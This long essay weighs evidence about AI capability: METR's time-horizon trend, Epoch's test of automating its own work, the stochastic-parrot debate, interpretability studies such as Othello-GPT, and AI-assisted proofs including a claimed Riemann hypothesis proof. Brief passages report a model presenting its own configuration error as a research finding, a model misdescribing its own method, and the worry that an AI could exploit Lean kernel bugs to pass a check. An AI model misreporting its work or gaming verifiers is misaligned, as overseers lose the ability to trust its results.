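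ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data to see how much the results depend on the human task times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because an error that made every task look twice as long would double every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the longest tasks to its strongest people. Their times would be too short for a typical expert, which would make the newest models' horizons too low compared with older ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

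Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to the original guess. The harder tasks make the comparison inexact, but the guess was still more accurate than most forecasts about AI.

### The gap between scores and work

If the trend continued, models would reach tasks a working month long, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's measure doesn't establish this. The best evidence of the gap between completing long tasks and replacing workers comes from Epoch, which also publishes one of the main composite scores.

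Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its employees judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong tested the newer models in November and found that none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

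A model can score 65% and still produce almost no usable work. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 65%, independently, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% it would succeed 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows how scores could rise steadily for years while models finish almost no work, before models suddenly start finishing a great deal of it. Hong and colleagues expect something like this. They had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step.

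The failures were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but still crammed too much into its own.

Narayanan and his collaborator, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, had predicted such a gap. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work, which depends on context and has no answer key. Bar exam questions, for example, are unlike most of what a lawyer does in a day. They add that even a capable system spreads slowly, because organisations have to change how they work and, in risky fields, make sure the system is safe, and better benchmark results don't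 speed up either process.

The part of this argument about institutions is probably correct, but it has little to do with intelligence, because a person's intelligence doesn't depend on whether anyone hires them. Only the claim that test scores overstate ability on unscored work bears on what the tests measure, and METR's newer results partly support it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

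Defenders of the scores can reply that models are weaker at work that is hard to score but are still improving at it. On METR's evaluation-design tasks, the best models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" it. In its original study, METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If that continues, performance on hard-to-score work will follow benchmark performance with a lag of months or years. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so neither side can yet show how long the lag is.

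Another reply is that Epoch's standard is too high for a test of intelligence. An able newcomer would also miss some of the requirements in the first week, because much of what Epoch's employees know is not written down. The right comparison for such a test would be skilled outsiders with the same files and instructions. This could excuse a cluttered chart, but it is a weak excuse for Astra's pilot experiment, because someone who knew nothing of Epoch's habits could still notice that an empty answer might be the experimenter's own fault.

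The strongest evidence that high scores carry over to real work comes from AI research. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the newspaper summary gives its estimate as possibly a factor of two, which would be a large effect on difficult work. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. AI research also suits AI unusually well, because so much of it consists of writing code and running experiments that a computer can score. A doubling there would therefore give Narayanan and Kapoor little evidence about AI's effect in law firms or hospitals.

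## Whether text-trained models have inner models of the world

Composite scores and time horizons both measure what a model produces. Some critics think that no test of a model's text could show understanding, because a system might write the right things without knowing what they are about. Searle's Chinese room was one version of this objection. Emily Bender argues from how language models are trained to claims about what they will fail at and what is missing inside them. Researchers have since been able to check some of those claims.

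### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at finding statistical patterns but knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, it can predict very accurately how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

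The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that after similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because good advice depends on knowing what the words refer to.

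The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (sounds, marks or bytes) and something outside language. Bender and Koller write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand e is to work out i.
2. A language model learns only from form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation.
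4. Therefore a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

The premise that models learn only from form was true of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. It is much less true now, because companies also train models on pictures, human ratings and the results of running programs. Bender and Koller say that a system might learn some meaning from such extra information, so their argument, taken strictly, doesn't cover most of the models at the top of today's leaderboards.

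The premise that form contains too little information had an early setback. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to continue the words "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that such addition was beyond any pure language model. The same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing some solved examples. GPT-2 had also suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They may have read a lot of such advice, but Bender and Koller's argument was meant to hold however long the octopus listened.

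They also considered models that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added that it might just mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding, but by that reasoning they could keep their conclusion whatever the models did.

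### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about the social and environmental harms of large models. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning.

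The paper makes two testable claims. The first is that models pass tests of understanding by using shortcuts, which careful changes to the questions will expose. This described BERT well, since it scored close to zero on parts of the HANS test, but it fits the best models of 2026 much less well. The second claim draws a conclusion about what is inside the network from the data used to train it. It says that the text a model produces isn't grounded in "any model of the world", and can't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

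### Meaning without reference

The best-known reply is that meaning doesn't depend on reference in the way the octopus story assumes. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) uses the example of a postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps, so the paper argues that the things the word refers to can't fix its meaning for us. Its meaning depends on its conceptual role, which is its relations to other concepts such as payment, letters and delivery. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" also have meanings, although nobody can point to either.

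On this view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but may know a good deal of the rest. People who had never heard of H₂O likewise knew only part of the meaning of "water". Piantadosi and Hill argue that human concepts produced the text, so the text carries traces of how those concepts are related. They compare recovering these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They don't claim that LLMs have the whole of human meaning.

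Their argument is persuasive for "justice" but weaker for "coconut". Even if the octopus understood perfectly how coconuts relate to palms, shells and milk, it couldn't pick one out on the beach, and picking out objects is a large part of how people use such words.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen also try to show that LLMs' words can refer to things in the world. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) draws on the idea that a speaker's words can refer to things the speaker has never encountered. You can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because you belong to a community that uses the name for it. LLMs learn from what that community wrote, so they might inherit the reference. Whether they do depends on what it takes to belong to the community. Repeating its words isn't enough, because a parrot that picked up "Andromeda" from an astronomer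 wouldn't be talking about a galaxy.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) tests the view that LLMs, like libraries, only pass on meaning that people put into the text. That view can explain much of the new text LLMs produce, because the words still have the meanings people gave them. It has more trouble explaining a name that a model invents for something nobody has written about, such as a new kind of bug it has just found in a program, because no earlier writer can have given that name its reference.

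Researchers were divided on this before ChatGPT. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Bender maintains her position in her 2026 article, writing that today's chatbots are more complex than ELIZA but are still "only manipulating linguistic form". She suggests that what looks like reasoning may only be the production of likely next words. She also says that claims about a model's capabilities are unsupported without a theory of how it gets its answers. Her demand for a theory is reasonable, but calling the output "likely next words" doesn't provide one. The likely next word in a calculation is the right answer, and the network needs some way to find it.

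Piantadosi and Hill agree with her that test scores aren't enough. They argue that researchers can't tell what a model means from its training data or design, and have to study how its internal states relate to one another.

### Reading a network's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict some fact from them. To find out whether a model keeps track of a box's contents in a story, for example, researchers could record the model's activations on thousands of stories, train a probe on most of these recordings to predict whether the box is full or empty, and test the probe on the rest.

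If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself. For example, if a network's activations simply preserved the list of moves in a game, a large enough probe could learn the rules and calculate the position. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. For a stronger test, they change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

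### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues did both in an experiment, first reported in 2022, that used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which squares.

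The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of up to 60 labels, one for each square played. The model was never given a board or the rules, so it was in much the same position as the octopus. Its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times. It did almost as well when the researchers left every game that began with one particular opening move out of the training data, so it wasn't relying on memorised games.

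They then trained a probe to classify each square as empty, black or white. The probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board (64 × 0.017 = 1.1). The same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of squares on an untrained network.

For the intervention, the researchers chose a position and adjusted the activations until the probe read one of the discs as the opposite colour. The list of moves stayed the same, so a model that didn't use the board information would have made the same predictions as before. Instead, Othello-GPT predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well for boards that can't occur in any real game, a result that memorised games can't explain.

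A simpler probe had failed on the same network. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that it worked well when used to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researchers may have tested for it using the wrong categories.

Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to the idea that a system trained only on sequences of symbols can't form a model of what produced them. But text doesn't determine the state of the world the way the moves in an Othello game completely determine the board. A defender of the octopus argument can also correctly point out that Othello-GPT does not connect its labels to squares on a wooden board, though this would matter less to someone who thinks that meaning lies in relations.

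### How Claude adds and rhymes

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of a much larger network, its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke down the model's activations into features, patterns that tend to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a number ending in 6. They then traced how features influenced one another as the model produced an answer.

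When the model added 36 and 59, two processes ran in parallel. One estimated that the total was in the low nineties. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. The features for the last digit were also active in different kinds of text, including one where the model had to work out the year of a journal volume. The model had therefore learned a reusable method, although not the one taught in schools.

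When the researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. People explain addition this way in the text the model learned from, but the researchers had found a different method inside the model. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used. People misdescribe their own thinking too, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model can't add.

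In another test, the model had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed.

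A system that chooses its rhyme in advance and builds a line towards it is plainly not working "haphazardly", but planning a line of verse doesn't require a model of anything outside language. The researchers also studied a simplified copy of the network, though they checked their findings by intervening on the original. They said their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

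### Orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin experiments, has produced the best-known evidence on the other side. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with the moon almost literally. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from their shapes, and Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force. The researchers asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also found the force.

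They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, producing 20 billion tokens. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on this data. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then gave the network a small amount of further training on a related task, predicting the force on each planet. They reasoned that a learner's guesses from a few examples show what it already assumes. Someone who knows Newton's law needs very few examples, because the force is always proportional to m₁m₂ ÷ r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

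The network's predictions for our own solar system were poor, even though it had seen 1% of the true forces. The researchers also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different nonsensical formulas. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and not on distance. The search found Newton's law every time when it was run on a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

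Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello. They gave each network small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, and checked whether it treated two games alike when they had reached the same board. The trained transformer scored 0.70 out of a perfect 1, and so did a transformer that had never seen a game. The trained one often treated different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with Li's result, because a network can use the board to choose legal moves without using it for anything else.

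One objection to the orbit experiment is that, as Kepler showed, predicting an orbit doesn't require any knowledge of forces, so the network might have had a good model of ellipses. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined Vafa's trained network and found that it lacked even an accurate map of space. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. Because gravitational force depends on distance, a network that represented distances inaccurately had little chance of learning the law.

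Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to keep small errors from building up. When a network received up to 100 earlier positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999).

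The limit of two positions makes the network's problem much narrower. For short time steps of length Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The network has the two positions, so it only needs to work out the acceleration, which comes from the force. Liu and colleagues therefore got much of the way to Newton's law by removing the alternative. They used one planet at a time and a fixed sun, and they used probes but no intervention like the one on Othello-GPT. Their result shows that a transformer can represent the force, and that Vafa's negative result depended heavily on how his team set up the problem. It also supports Vafa's main point that good predictions don't guarantee a network has found the law behind them, because the networks with the longer view predicted orbits better but represented the force less well.

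### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun has argued for years that prediction of this kind is the wrong route to intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he defines a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A system with such a model can plan in a situation it has never faced by predicting the results of possible actions. He thinks a pure LLM can't do this because it writes one likely word after another without searching for a sequence that reaches a goal.

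LeCun also thinks that predicting every detail is hopeless outside language. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next word, but no system can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Scientists handle this problem by ignoring some details. The gas laws, for example, relate pressure to temperature and ignore the positions of individual molecules. LeCun's alternative, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), trains one network to summarise its input and another to predict the next summary, so that the summaries omit unpredictable details.

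Finally, he complains that companies patch LLMs by training them on more and more questions. He says there are always others they haven't covered, and on those a model that seemed brilliant suddenly looks stupid. That claim now looks too strong, given how few mistakes the best models made on *Humanity's First Exam*. But most of those mistakes were visual, as we would expect from his argument about images.

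Othello-GPT meets LeCun's definition in one tiny world, because its record of the board changes correctly with each move. GPT-6 Astra's symbolic notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games recorded what each control did, and they come closer to a model that a system can plan with. LeCun could reply that Astra isn't a pure LLM, as he already says of systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best. But his argument would then apply to fewer and fewer of the systems that people use.

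### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, returned to studying models' output, for evidence about what produces it. They asked whether a model's answers to many different questions about one uncertain fact fit together as if they came from a single belief. The facts were whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would give the higher result.

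The researchers asked the model 16 questions for each of 500 cases in each area. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision. One offered a bet that would win four points if the fact was true and lose one point if it was false, which is worth taking if the chance that it is true is above 20%. Another bet would win only two points and still lose one, so the chance has to be above 33%. A model that puts the chance at 30% should take the first bet and refuse the second.

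Smolin and Wilder represented the belief as one number between 0 and 1, estimated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the strongest models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted their method to two of the areas and tested it on the third. Weaker models were much less consistent. They were often more reluctant to act when the same decision was framed as a bet, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest model.

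This is good evidence that the answers of strong models are coherent, and it would be odd if haphazard stitching produced that coherence. It is weaker evidence that the models have beliefs. A short program that calculated a patient's risk from a formula and compared it with each threshold would pass the test perfectly, but few people would say it believed anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that LLMs have beliefs. They also leave open whether a belief has to involve a particular kind of internal state.

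### Which mechanisms would count

Studying a network's internals can settle some claims about what it contains. Bender, Gebru and colleagues inferred from the training data that a language model couldn't contain any model of the world, but Othello-GPT shows that such inferences are unreliable. It is harder to settle whether an internal structure amounts to understanding, because researchers have different requirements. Piantadosi and Hill hold that the right relations among internal states are enough for some meaning. LeCun requires predictions of what an action would do. Vafa and colleagues require the same structure to guide the model on new tasks, and Liu and colleagues require it to capture the law that produced the data. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires a link to something outside language, so none of these properties is enough without one.

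Some of these standards would also exclude people. In a 1980 experiment, many university students thought that a ball shot out of a curved tube would keep curving, though it actually goes straight. Their model of the physical world didn't include Newton's laws, but it was a rough one that works for most everyday purposes. Vafa's network falls further short of these standards than the students did, because the rules it seemed to follow changed from one set of solar systems to the next.

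A more useful experiment than asking the octopus about bears would be to bring it ashore, show it a few objects with their names, and see how many others it can then name by itself. If listening had taught it nothing about meaning, it would have to learn every word from the beginning. Piantadosi and Hill cite two similar studies. In one, a model trained only on text had learned much about which colours are close to which. In the other, LLMs needed only a few examples linking words to real things to match the remaining words correctly. A handful of examples can't contain the meanings of all the other words a model then gets right, so it must have learned a good deal about those from text, even if Bender and Koller could rightly say that the examples supplied the grounding.

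## Proofs of open mathematical problems

Proofs of open problems are another kind of evidence, because a system can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found before. A computer can also check every step, so nobody has to judge whether the system understood the proof.

Before 2026, AI's best-known results in mathematics came from problems whose answers somebody already knew. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, but the organisers had solutions to all of them and expected talented teenagers to solve three in four and a half hours. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is much harder, and its top level, Tier 4, consists of unpublished research-level problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September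 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. Somebody already knew the answers to the Tier 4 problems too, and a model could reach a correct answer by a faulty argument.

An open problem has no answer key to leak, but sometimes a problem is called open only because nobody has noticed the solution. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). When OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems, the mathematician who runs the list of Erdős problems called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the answers were already in print. A famous problem is much less likely to have an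 overlooked solution, since specialists would know if someone had solved it.

Benchmark scores count failures as well as successes, but a company can announce that its system solved open problems without saying how many others the system tried. Open problems are a worse test in this respect, because the announcements show what a system can do at its best but not how often it succeeds.

### From May to October 2026

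In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős guessed in 1946 that the maximum number grows only slightly faster than n, and the model showed that he was wrong. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the conjecture as the first somewhat famous problem solved by an LLM. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September.

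On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, while Williams counts 706 significant results. One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. An example of such a problem is splitting a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is as hard as solving a whole class of problems that computer scientists believe no fast program can solve. In *The Mathocalypse*, a post about the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture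 for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Many of these results came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author could write the numbers as a + a and b + b, then show that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b). The kernel would accept this rearrangement only if a rule permitted it. The check is the same whether the author found the steps by insight, luck or copying.

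A valid Lean proof doesn't support a claimed theorem if it proves a different statement. If someone defined "prime" so that every positive whole number is prime, Lean would accept a very short proof that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Less blatant mismatches have occurred in real results. Novaknown reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files in OpenAI's October release didn't state the theorem that the matching paper claimed. OpenAI also withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a related problem with Navier–Stokes, where Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

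### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for any s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on a single line.

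The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. Adding up 1/ln x for every number from two to a million predicts about 78,627 primes, which is 129 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in predicting the number of primes up to n never gets much bigger than √n. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that the error would then stay below √n × ln n ÷ (8π) for all but small n. For a million, that limit is about 550. A single zero off the line would make the error far larger for some values of n.

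AI had been getting closer to the Riemann Hypothesis for months. In August, after a short request, Claude raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product of asking about the hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the full hypothesis. Even a share of 100% wouldn't prove it, because a few zeros off the line among infinitely many wouldn't change the percentage. In October OpenAI's release included a proof that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. Aaronson (2026) says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

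On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The note also announced a proof of the generalized version, which makes the same claim about related functions that track particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 3. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, and they are almost always wrong. Unlike most of them, Alpöge is a serious number theorist, and he published Lean code instead of a paper.

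### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The proof goes back to an idea of the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who in the 1960s found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at each solution. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2, because the factor x − 2 appears three times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting multiplicity, so if it has multiplicity m at every solution, there are at most d ÷ m solutions. If the degree is 1,000 and the multiplicity is 10, there are at most 100 solutions.

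It is hard to do the same with whole numbers, because mathematicians find a polynomial's repeated factors by differentiating it, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a number like 12.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's note, which describes how they got around this. Alpöge had them close to combining two quite different ideas in a toy setting, a much simpler version of the problem, and then guided them to the corresponding situation in number theory. This led them to theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. They considered applying a long chain of lifts, each imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X lifts for the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge gave this as one of tens of examples that would make mathematicians "fall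 out of their chairs". He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

His timeline starts with a result on Stepanov's method in OpenAI's release of 6 October and ends with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November, so the final stage took under six weeks. Almost nobody had expected a proof so soon. The prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus a week earlier was 2035, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

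The account of who did what relies on Alpöge's word. He works for the company that sells Claude, which gives him a reason to exaggerate Claude's part, but a mathematician who wanted credit for the most famous proof in the subject would have had an equally strong reason to exaggerate his own.

### The checks

The code came to 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, about seven times the size of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Alpöge explained that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had happened to publish four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Within a day, volunteers had answered all of them, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out:

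| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the real one? | Yes. Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it without errors. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical. |
| Could it exploit a fault in Lean? | Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. |

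Aaronson takes the worry about faults in Lean seriously. Earlier bugs in its kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a weakness. He nevertheless bet that the proof would stand. The volunteers addressed the worry by using checkers that were unlikely to share a bug. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, assuming only standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also ran a full check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second, independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

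Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months studying the draft. Within about eight hours, Vakil updated the post to say that people using AI models were finding problems in the proof. Experts could read Masullo's argument, which had gaps, but nobody could read Alpöge and Claude's correct proof.

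### What mathematicians have learned from it

At first they learned little beyond the fact that the hypothesis is true. Only one file contained comments. Volunteers mapped the code and found that the final argument uses just 6.6% of it (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). The rest builds the tools, including whole theories that mathematicians had developed long ago but nobody had written in Lean. When the volunteers tried to delete code that the theorem didn't use, they could remove only about 8%, and the shortened version wouldn't compile.

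On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. That would be a little under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics by Jay's rough conversion. Rubinstein confirmed that six kernels accept the rewrite. A second edition of about 300,000 lines includes explanations for human readers.

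Rubinstein has also been writing a guide with the help of several AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of these claims outright, so a reader can follow the outline of the argument but has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

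Tao ranked three AI-assisted results that came out on 20 November by how "digested" they were. He put the Riemann proof last, behind a readable proof about a simpler set of fluid equations and a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes. He had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The chain of theta lifts may be such a connection, but Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will work elsewhere.

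### A counterexample in five pages

Twelve days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released a result of a very different size, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space around. If you stretch a rubber sheet sideways, every point on the horizontal axis stays on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The space is a Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. The invariant subspace must also be closed, meaning that it contains every point that its own points get arbitrarily close to.

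In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, but in spaces that have lengths and no angles. Claude's paper describes one in a Hilbert space, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports that the paper is five pages long and passed a machine check. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, credits the work to an internal Claude research model and says that Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The Lean version has 3,753 lines, and the site ran it through three kernels. Two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, claimed that the answer was yes, so both must be wrong.

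### The parrots

People who argue about these results often mix up whether the proofs are valid, whether anyone understands them, and whether Claude understands them. The proofs are valid, and the remaining disagreement is about understanding and intelligence.

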